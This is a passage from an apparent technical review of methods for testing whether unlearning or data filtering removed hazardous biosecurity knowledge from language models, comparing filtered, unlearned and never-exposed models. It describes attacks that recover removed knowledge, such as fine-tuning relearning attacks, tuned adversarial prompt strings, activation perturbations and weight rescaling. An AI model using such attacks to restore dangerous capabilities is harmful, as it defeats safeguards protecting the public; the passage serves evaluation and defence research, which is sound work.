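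Filtering didn't significantly lower the scores for natural science, prose, code or MMLU at the chosen threshold. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. Natural science scores fell most when the filter was too strict, as one would expect if ordinary chemistry and biology text is hard to separate from the hazardous kind.

### How much ignorance each filter achieved

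Applying Anthropic's formula to the *Deep Ignorance* scores gives a rough comparison. The rows marked "all questions" include the WMDP biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Models and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| Weak filter, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| Strong filter, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
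| Weak filter, 868 questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| Strong filter, 868 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| Weak filter, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |
| Strong filter, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 105% |

The strong filter's reduction on the cloze test is above 100% because that model did slightly worse than guessing. The same model's reduction is 42% or 105% depending on the type of question, so the choice of test matters more here than the choice of filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues measured harmful knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, and might have found a larger reduction if they had left out the answer options.

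The fairest comparison is with the rows for all questions, where filtering in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the advantage over guessing by 42% to 46%. Given the errors in both experiments, that isn't far enough above Anthropic's 33% to show that one filter worked better. The unfiltered models differ more clearly. Anthropic's scored less than 9 points above guessing, which left little knowledge for a filter to remove, while the *Deep Ignorance* model scored almost 28 points above. Anthropic's filtered and unfiltered models would also be poor controls for another test, because their scores are only 2.9 points apart.

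### Using the pairs to check absence tests

EleutherAI released 18 *Deep Ignorance* models, trained with identical settings except for the filters and any safeguards added afterward. The unfiltered and filtered models provide the two controls that an absence test needs. Researchers can also apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check whether the result is more like that model or a filtered one.

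An unlearned model can't replace the filtered one as a control. If a probe finds something in an unlearned model, either the unlearning failed or the probe gave a false alarm, and the researcher can't tell which from the model's history. With a filtered model, the researcher has independent, if imperfect, evidence about what went into training. As *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* explains, even complete filtering guarantees only that the weights carry no information from the documents removed.

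EleutherAI also released up to 101 intermediate versions of each pretraining run and 11 of each annealing run, which help to show when a model learned something. The unfiltered model scored 36.1% on the cloze test before annealing and only 36.3% afterward, so nearly all the knowledge this test detects came from ordinary web pages, not from the academic papers added at the end. The multiple-choice score rose by almost five points during annealing, perhaps because that stage included many practice questions.

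*Bergson* (2026) presents software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data. In one case study, the software's developers fine-tuned the strong-filter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the hazardous papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. They then removed the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates and trained again. The model's loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. An unfiltered model would already have known some of the material, making it harder to attribute the result to particular tokens.

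Although there are 18 models, the pairs are of limited use because the unfiltered model doesn't know very much. If it answered correctly whenever it knew the answer and guessed otherwise, its cloze score of 36.3% means it knew about 15% of the answers, or roughly 160 of the 1,076. Only those questions can show whether a test detects knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports the same problem with matched models built to evaluate influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a model's output. Of 601 facts with enough support in one training corpus, the full model knew only 52 that the filtered one didn't. For a Wikipedia corpus, the count was 261 of 3,221.

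Results from these models may not carry over to more capable ones. On all the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2024, scored 72.4%. A more capable model might work out more of the answers from permitted biology, which would raise its false-positive floor. The *Deep Ignorance* models also weren't trained to follow instructions, so researchers can't use them to calibrate tests that question a model in conversation.

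Filtering also appears to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, which had removed toxic and harmful content from the training text of one of them. Fine-tuning made the filtered model comply with harmful requests almost as easily as the unfiltered one, and putting examples of compliance in the prompt worked even better on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. If they are right, a filtered model is a suitable reference for testing what another model knows, but not how it tends to behave.

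## What elicitation draws out of models that never saw the data

Elicitation gives a model solved examples, a tuned prompt or further training. If its score then rises, the knowledge may already have been in the weights. But the tester may also have supplied the knowledge, or taught the model to notice clues in the questions. A model that never saw the data can improve only in the last two ways, so its score after the same elicitation is the test's false-positive floor, the score a model can reach without prior knowledge.

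### Better guesses about invented authors

Fine-tuning, for example, made Phi-1.5 more accurate on questions about TOFU authors it had never read about. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. They plot its accuracy on other questions on an axis from 47.5% to 60%, so the gain was at most about 12 points. Phi-1.5 apparently got nearly half the questions right before any fine-tuning.

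The questions must therefore contain clues. An author's name may suggest a nationality, for example, and the nationality a native language. Fine-tuning can also teach a model what kind of answer tends to be correct. Some of the gain could be real learning, if the training and held-out questions cover some of the same authors. Feng and colleagues say the held-out questions are about different people, but there are ten questions per author, so that is true only if they kept each author's questions together. The paper doesn't explain how they split them.

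Researchers had already met this problem with tuned prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied prompts designed to bring facts out of the language model BERT. Each prompt covered one type of fact, such as people's birthplaces. Researchers tuned it on up to 1,000 examples and tested it on other facts of the same type. They assumed that the examples could not give away the test facts, because knowing that Dante was born in Florence does not help predict where John Donne was born.

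The assumption was wrong. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same examples without a language model, predicted 24.6% of the test facts. It had learned, for instance, that an organization with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA. One tuning method even found prompts that got some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random weights.

Zhong and colleagues then counted a test fact as easy if the classifier could predict it, or if a BERT could after they erased its knowledge and fine-tuned it on the examples. AutoPrompt searches for words to put in the prompt, while OptiPrompt tunes the numerical input directly.

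| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 11 points overall but by only 2.4 points on the hard facts, so most of its advantage came from facts that could be predicted from the examples. OptiPrompt still beats the handwritten prompts by 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is stronger evidence that BERT knew them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might have predicted some of those facts too.

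### How much a prompt can carry

Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to an attack by Łucki and colleagues on a model unlearned with RMU. The attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes the model answer questions correctly when placed in front of them. Although the search used fewer than ten questions, the string raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues compare the information in the correct answers with the information that the string could hold:

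answers: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Choosing among four options takes two bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 15. The attack string could therefore contain the answers itself, so they argue that the attack can't show whether the model still knew them.

The first figure is actually too high, because a model gets some answers right by luck. In information theory, the minimum needed to answer four-option questions with 55% accuracy is:

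2 − h(0.55) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29 bits per question

In this formula, h(0.55) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, about 0.99 bits. The formula gives about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, and the string can hold almost four times that many.

The string has room for the answers, but it is hard to see how they could have got there. The search had direct access to the correct answers to fewer than ten questions, which amount to less than 20 bits, and not to the answers to the more than a thousand others. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which knew many of the answers, but only on the text used in the search.

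A string could more plausibly carry a rule of thumb. "Choose the longest answer" takes very little information to express and scores 46% on these questions. A string that only pushed the model toward long answers could account for two-thirds of the improvement.

Feng and colleagues also tried to show that a prompt can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it overfit to them, then used seven of the questions to tune a string on that copy. When they put the string in front of the questions, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. However, much of this biology may have been in the original model's pretraining data, so the string could have helped it use knowledge it already had, or simply guess better. Running the experiment on one of the *Deep Ignorance* filtered models would make the first explanation much less likely.

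The attack on the RMU model also looks different when the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing a letter.

| Model | Choosing a letter | Producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| Unlearned | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| Unlearned, with the string | 53.9% | 26.3% |

The string restored about 70% of the lost accuracy in the first case and 32% in the second. Accuracy more than doubled in the second case, though Feng and colleagues describe this as little improvement, and a habit of picking long options is less useful when the model must produce the text. The unlearned model therefore probably retained some of the biology, but less than the multiple-choice score suggests. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a similar discrepancy after fine-tuning. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered multiple-choice answers appeared genuine, and the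 others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

Requiring a prompt to be short limits how much information it can supply. The *adversarial compression ratio* divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it. A high ratio makes it unlikely that the prompt contained the text. Feng and colleagues measured this ratio for answers to WMDP biology questions and found a median of 2.5 in the original model and 1.25 in the RMU model. But any fluent model can complete a common phrase from a short cue, so interpreting these ratios also requires comparing them with ratios from a model that never saw the data.

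### Questions that give themselves away

To measure how well the WMDP biology questions can be answered from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 to create the stricter set of 868 questions. For the cloze test, they instead removed 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice.

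The tuned string's 53.9% is thus no higher than a good model can score without reading the questions. The three models in this test were much larger than the RMU model, though, so they may have been better at using clues. Fine-tuning on five examples brought the RMU model to 62.4%, which is harder to attribute to clues.

On the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed, the strong-filter model scored 49.1% and the weak-filter model 56.8%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 73.3%, so knowledge of biology still helped. One question is about what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, and a model that knows some virology could pick out the true description without seeing the question. Removing such questions lowers the scores of models that never saw the data, but it also discards some questions that a knowledgeable model would answer from what it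 knows.

Some elicitation methods exploit these clues further. O'Brien and colleagues searched for disturbances to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbances while the model answered the test questions. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. Both scores should have risen if the disturbances had brought out hidden knowledge of biology, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A tester who used this attack on an unlearned model and looked only at the multiple-choice score could easily report that unlearning had failed even if it had worked.

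They also tried to teach the models false biology, hoping that false beliefs would make the models even harder to teach. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version kept the papers plausible but replaced advanced facts with false ones, and the other filled them with misplaced school-level cell biology. They added these documents to the last stage of pretraining. The models learned slightly more slowly in some fine-tuning attacks, but otherwise the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

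O'Brien and colleagues suggest that biology-like text made the models pay more attention to biological concepts, which helped them use clues in the questions. Some true information may also have survived, because Claude was instructed to leave common knowledge alone in the first version. In either case, a score can rise after training on deliberately wrong biology text. A tester who fine-tunes an unlearned model on real papers should therefore also try corrupted ones, since a similar gain from both would suggest that the facts in the papers weren't responsible.

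### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test meant to keep the tester from supplying the answers. They divide the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other, then fine-tune the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. Roger explains in a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer. Trying won't help it answer questions about the second group if those facts are really gone.

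They also define what it means for a fact to be gone. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the original model had learned that date. If unlearning fully removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In formal terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, so nobody could work out the answer from the weights. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

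For most experiments they used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Some sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events. The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on random wrong answers. They measured success as:

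recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

Both models first go through the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not seriously damaged the model's other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger used randomly generated names and birth years to measure how well a model scores without the knowledge being tested. They fine-tuned a Llama model that had never seen any of this data on some of the birth years, and its best accuracy on the others was 31.2%, compared with 25% from guessing. The names carry no information about the birth years, so much of the excess probably comes from how Deeb and Roger chose the score. They tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result. With so few questions, the best of 36 scores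 will usually be a few points above the true average. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same test but reduces this effect by averaging accuracy over several passes before taking the maximum.

The recovery rate doesn't subtract the floor, which matters most when the rate is low. Deeb and Roger also taught Llama the birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to about 35% accuracy, only about four points above the floor. Almost none of the knowledge could have survived, even though the rate makes it look like a third did.

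The results for pretraining facts are more secure. A recovery rate of 88% could occur without any retained knowledge only if a model that had never read about the events scored nearly nine-tenths as high as the original. That is hard to believe for questions such as whether Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978. It is more plausible for WMDP questions with obvious clues. Nobody could measure the floor directly for either set, because there is no available version of Llama 3 that never read about these subjects.

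As a positive control, they also taught a model the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while allowing only the second half to change, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and training on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

The design depends on the two groups of facts being independent, which is hard to arrange with real facts. WMDP has several questions about the same facts, including near-duplicates, so training on one can teach the answer to another. After aggressive filtering, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Invented data can also contain mistakes. In an early version of the birthday data, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the test seemed to recover the forgotten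 information. After a reviewer's question led them to correct this, most of the information no longer came back for two of the three methods.

Independence may be impossible for skills, because practice on some programming problems makes a model better at others. Improvement on those other problems therefore doesn't show that the skill was there before. A low score also doesn't guarantee that facts are gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model, so bringing back some would not bring back the rest.

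### Subtracting the floor

An elicitation test can fail in so many ways that testers have to measure its floor. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures used with TOFU on 30 models that had learned the forget set and 30 that had not. The standard measure of shared wording had an AUC of only 0.79, which means that if one model is picked at random from each group, the one without the knowledge will score as more knowledgeable about a fifth of the time. The truth ratio had the highest AUC, 0.95. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests 20 measures in the same way.

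A tester who has a suitable never-exposed model can subtract the floor as follows:

1. Separate the facts used for elicitation from those used for testing, and remove questions that other models can answer from the options alone.
2. Apply the same elicitation to the original, unlearned and never-exposed models, with the same examples, amount of training and rule for choosing the best result. Tune any prompt separately for each model.
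3. Take the never-exposed model's score after elicitation as the floor, and calculate the share of knowledge retained.
4. Repeat with different random seeds, and with questions that show no options.

The calculation in the third step is:

share retained = (unlearned − never-exposed) ÷ (original − never-exposed)

Suppose accuracy after elicitation is 66% for the original model, 55% for the unlearned model and 41% for the never-exposed model. The recovery rate is 55 ÷ 66, or 83%, but the unlearned model retains 14 points of the original model's 25-point advantage over the never-exposed model, or 56%. With 300 questions, the 14-point difference has a standard error of about four points, not counting variation from retraining.

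The formula uses final scores instead of gains because a badly damaged model can start below the floor. If unlearning had pushed a model's accuracy down to 15% and elicitation raised it to 41%, the model would gain 26 points, while a never-exposed model that rose from 33% to 41% would gain only 8. The larger gain would not be evidence of retained knowledge, since both models end with the same score. Dorna and colleagues compare gains when they train models on the forget set again, but they first exclude models that have lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that handle both images and text, and gives both models the same training budget.

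Matching the budget is easier than deciding how large it should be. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the elicitation may add, but admit that their ways of measuring this are rough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy and loss can improve whether training teaches a model something or only brings out what it already knows. It proposes measuring, in bits, how much task-relevant information training stores in the weights.

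The subtraction also assumes that the facts a model retains are no easier to guess than the others. If the unlearned model retains mainly guessable facts, the formula understates how much it retained. A tester with several never-exposed models can avoid this by sorting the questions by how hard they are to guess, as Zhong and colleagues did, and comparing models only on the hard ones. The models used for sorting shouldn't also set the floor, since some questions will look hard only because those models guessed wrong.

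## How fast never-exposed models learn the withheld material

Most fine-tuning tests give each model the same amount of training and compare their scores. A tester can also measure how much training each model needs to reach a given score. An unlearned model that still has some of the knowledge in its weights should relearn the material faster than a never-exposed model learns it.

This idea is older than most work on language models. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, point out that an attacker could time how long a network takes to fine-tune on some examples, and use the result to judge whether it had trained on them before. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a score that compares this time with a retrained model's:

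Anamnesis Index = relearning time of the unlearned model ÷ relearning time of the retrained model

Relearning time is the number of passes through the forget set that a model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy. The index is the unlearned model's relearning time divided by the retrained model's, and a value near 1 counts as successful unlearning. If the unlearned model needs two passes and the retrained model needs ten, the index is 0.2, which suggests that the unlearned model retains some of the information. *UNO* (2025) makes a similar comparison for image generators, after 50 training steps on 20 forgotten examples.

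A low index is reasonable evidence that a model has retained knowledge. Learning the material no faster than a never-exposed model is much weaker evidence that it has retained nothing, because many other things can slow a model's learning and hide the advantage that retained knowledge would give it.

### Damaged models

General damage is the simplest of these. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B unlearned on WMDP. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little, and so did versions that unlearning had barely changed, since they had almost nothing to regain. A tester who looked only at the gain could mistake either kind for successful unlearning.

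Long training on other material can also make a model slow to relearn. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but their activations represented those rules for far longer. While they did, the models relearned the rules faster than a network starting from random weights. Once the representations had decayed, the models relearned most levels of the grammar more slowly than that network did.

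A network with random weights has no knowledge of the rules, so a model that learns them even more slowly can't have less. Earlier research cited by Luo and colleagues found that training can reduce a network's ability to learn new things, partly because its weights grow large.

### Suppression during pretraining

A model can also learn one subject slowly while remaining good at most others. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and pretrained models of four sizes on educational web text. For the filtered models, they ranked the documents by medical content, removed the highest-ranked fifth of the text, and trained only on the rest.

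Glarou and Jaggi trained the suppressed models on the same remaining text, but after every 50 training steps they added one step of gradient ascent on removed documents. The documents used for ascent were the most medical ones and made up 5% of the original text. They also applied RMU to the filtered models after pretraining, using the same amount of medical text.

They then fine-tuned every model on biomedical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that loss fastest. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

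| Parameters | Filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Filtered and suppressed | Suppressed ÷ filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The suppressed models were trained on medical documents, though only to become worse at predicting them, so they don't count as never-exposed models. Despite this exposure, they learned medical text more slowly than the filtered models at every size. If learning speed measured retained knowledge, the largest suppressed model would know far less medicine than a model that had read almost none.

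Gradient ascent may have removed some of the medical knowledge that even the filtered models had, which came from ordinary biology and from documents that slipped past the filter. But the suppressed models' predictions are worse than a lack of knowledge seems to explain. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's PubMed loss was only 0.21 nats above the unfiltered model's, so on average it gave each correct token about 81% as much probability as the unfiltered model did. The suppressed model's loss was 8.04 nats above the unfiltered model's, so it gave each correct token about one three-thousandth as much on average.

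The suppressed model therefore started further behind, but this explains only part of the delay. The RMU model started 4.05 nats behind the filtered model but needed only 0.05 million more tokens. In another experiment, Glarou and Jaggi compared two ways of suppressing a 113-million-parameter model. One left it 0.47 nats behind and the other 10.99 nats behind, yet both models needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the filtered model.

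The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact ratio of 20. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model caught up in two or three steps, while the suppressed one took about 51. The ratio is therefore about 25 if the filtered model took two steps and 17 if it took three. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, so their experiment doesn't show how much the result would vary between pretraining runs. Still, the suppressed model was the slowest at all four sizes.

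Checking for general damage wouldn't have revealed the problem. The largest suppressed model had a loss on ordinary retained text only 0.01 nats above the unfiltered model's. It did somewhat worse than the filtered model on biology questions, but the difference was far smaller than on medical questions.

An unlearning method could have the same side effect. Suppose a model keeps enough knowledge to learn the material twice as fast as a never-exposed model, but unlearning also makes it half as responsive to training on that subject. It would then learn at the same speed as the never-exposed model, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it had kept no knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether their suppressed models are slow because they know less or because they organize what they know differently.

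The delay can also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method designed to slow relearning under plain gradient descent, which applies one step size to every weight. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, relearning used Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight, and the method offered about as little protection as existing ones. Glarou and Jaggi's result depends less on the optimizer. They pretrained their main models with another optimizer, Muon, but in smaller experiments that used a version of Adam for both pretraining and fine-tuning, suppression still increased the fine-tuning needed by a factor of two to three.

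### A hundred thousand tokens or 300 million

The filtered models in *DETER* caught up quickly, and the largest needed only 0.10 million tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on about 3,000 times as much text, 305 million tokens of hazardous papers, and the models still did not reach the unfiltered model's level. The two results are compatible, mainly because the researchers measured different things.

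Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions. Much of predicting papers depends on style and common terminology, which a model can pick up in a few steps without learning many facts. Results from *DETER* suggest that the choice of measure matters a lot. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on correct answers to medical questions started 1.37 nats above the unfiltered model's. By the time its PubMed loss had caught up, the gap on the questions had grown to 1.54 nats.

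Medicine is also a broad subject that overlaps with the ordinary biology the filter left in, so a filtered model already knows much of the vocabulary. The hazardous papers, by contrast, contain many specialized facts that rarely appear elsewhere, and a model has to learn them one by one.

Scale explains some of the remaining difference. The largest models in *DETER* had about one billion parameters and roughly 20 billion training tokens, compared with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A smaller model with less training learns less, so it is easier for its filtered counterpart to match. Even as a share of pretraining text, the amounts of fine-tuning in the two papers still differ by a factor of about 100.

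Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate at which each model learned fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used the same rate in all their fine-tuning on hazardous papers, so a better-tuned attack might have needed fewer tokens. Neither number is therefore a general estimate of how fast never-exposed models learn. A tester has to measure that speed with the same material, success metric and training method used on the unlearned model.

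### Information and learning speed

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that even perfect removal of information does not determine how fast a model will learn it. They measure information as mutual information, which Deeb and Roger also used to define forgetting. Mutual information is zero when nothing about the removed material can be inferred from the model.

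Mutual information concerns what the model reveals now. Learning speed depends on how its outputs would respond to small changes in the weights. One of the paper's examples shows the difference with a model that has only two weights, a and b:

output = a × b × input

Suppose a model multiplies its input, which is +1 or −1, by two weights, a and b, and the correct output is the same number as the input. If a is 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the correct answer. If b is 1, a single step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises a to 1, and the model is then right every time. But if b is also 0, changing either weight alone has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the model never learns by this method. Both models give identical outputs before training, so those outputs can't show that one would learn in a single step and the other wouldn't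 learn at all.

A model can also keep all the information and still learn no faster than one that never had it. In another of the paper's examples, a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Training on an example labeled +1 or −1 moves the weight slightly toward the label, and each later training step on other data shrinks it back toward 0. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 later steps, the weight ends at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still reveals the label with certainty. But fine-tuning the model on that example with the same step size takes 19 steps to reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.01, the same number as for a model whose weight is 0.

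The second example shows that a model can retain information even if it learns the material at the same speed as a never-exposed model. The example is much simpler than a language model, and a real tester would have to deal with rounding and noise to read anything from such a small weight. The paper also reports tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, in which relearning generally took fewer steps when the target material had come later in training. Those tests support the claim that training order affects speed, but they didn't measure how much information remained.

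### The same outputs from different weights

In large networks, learning speed can also vary independently of knowledge. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Gradient descent adjusts the individual weights, so two models that start with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Rescaling one set of weights into another that gives the same outputs takes little computing power and no data.

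Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates of four questions each, and tested them on 100 others. They repeated each run three times with the training questions in a different order.

| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, other questions |
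|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row matters most for absence tests because its model learned more slowly than the strong-filter model, even though it had read all the hazardous text. Before fine-tuning, it gave the same answers as the ordinary unfiltered model, so it had lost no knowledge. A tester who relied on learning speed would have concluded that it knew nothing the strong-filter model didn't.

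In a smaller experiment in the paper, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four categories, then trained it to forget how to tell two of them apart. The model needed an average of 252 steps to relearn the distinction, while a control that had never trained on the news articles needed 75. In a single run, rescaling the first model reduced its relearning time from 280 steps to 25 without changing its outputs, so a model with the same outputs could relearn either more slowly or faster than the control. The control is imperfect because it hadn't learned the other two categories either, and the researchers didn't rescale it.

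### How far the *Deep Ignorance* result goes

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models to tampering an artifact of how the weights happen to represent the model, and suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. In their discussion section, they say more cautiously that removing information can't guarantee resistance by itself, but that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. The mathematics and the experiments support the more cautious claim much better.

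One reason is that the comparison is incomplete. They sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but didn't report the result of speeding up the unfiltered model, which might have put it ahead again. They themselves argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model, so the fair comparison would be between the fastest version of each.

The gap also remained on the questions held out for testing, where the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered model 60.0%. With only 100 questions, the standard error on each score is about five points, so this difference could be due to chance. Repeating the runs does little to reduce this uncertainty, because all three used the same test questions.

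The test was also far milder than the one whose result it challenges, with 293 updates on multiple-choice questions instead of about 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Some of the gain may have come from clues in the answer options, since always choosing the longest answer would score about the same as the ordinary filtered model's final 45.3%. Nobody has shown that rescaling would close the gap in the longer attack.

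Finally, the experiment used plain gradient descent with a single learning rate. The paper's mathematical account of how rescaling affects learning applies to that method, and Rosati and colleagues say that other optimizers need separate analysis. In one of their simpler experiments, a rescaling that slowed learning was equivalent to lowering the learning rate, so a tester could have undone the slowdown by raising the rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each *Deep Ignorance* model might have removed part of the effect.

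Despite these objections, learning the material at the same speed as a never-exposed model does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. One counterexample is enough to refute that inference, and the slowed unfiltered model is one, because it still had the knowledge but learned as slowly as a never-exposed model under the tester's chosen training.

### Reading a difference in speed

A large speed advantage over never-exposed models is still useful evidence of retained knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the circuit-broken model recovered far sooner than the filtered ones, and retained knowledge is the most natural explanation because the circuit-broken model had read the hazardous text. A small advantage is weaker evidence because rescaling can also change the number of updates. It changed the number by less than a factor of two in the *Deep Ignorance* test, but by a factor of 11 in the single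 BERT run.

Testers can make the comparison more reliable by tuning the optimizer and learning rate separately for each model and by using several never-exposed models. Where possible, they should also compare models that start from similar scores, since otherwise a model may seem to recover more just because it started lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* does this for two unlearning methods by saving the model after each pass of unlearning, attacking every saved version, and comparing those that started with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material.

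An even better test uses facts that the fine-tuning examples neither contain nor imply, as Deeb and Roger's did. Rescaling can make a model learn faster from the examples it sees, but it can't supply a fact that isn't in them. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The researchers conclude that the attack recovered little beyond what they had supplied. A never-exposed model trained in the same way would show whether even those nine answers required any retained knowledge.

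If an unlearned model learns no faster than the never-exposed ones, the result may still be useful to a developer who wants to make misuse harder. That developer needs to know how much fine-tuning the fastest available attack requires, whatever the reason for the delay. The never-exposed model then shows how much protection comes from withholding the data alone. In *DETER*, suppression increased the required fine-tuning twentyfold at one billion parameters, but the total was only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

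## Deciding which data to withhold when the target is a capability

All of these comparisons assume that someone has already chosen which data the reference model should lack. The choice is simple for a named dataset, because anyone with the same corpus and the same list of files would delete the same text before retraining. It is harder for a capability, such as the ability to help with weapons, because nobody can list the documents that produce it. A model might combine a paper on a pathogen with ordinary lessons on growing cells and general practice at following protocols, and most of that text has nothing to do with weapons.

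Useful passages also appear in documents about other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a sentence or two of French, and researchers could still get the model to produce basic French.

### A request without a list

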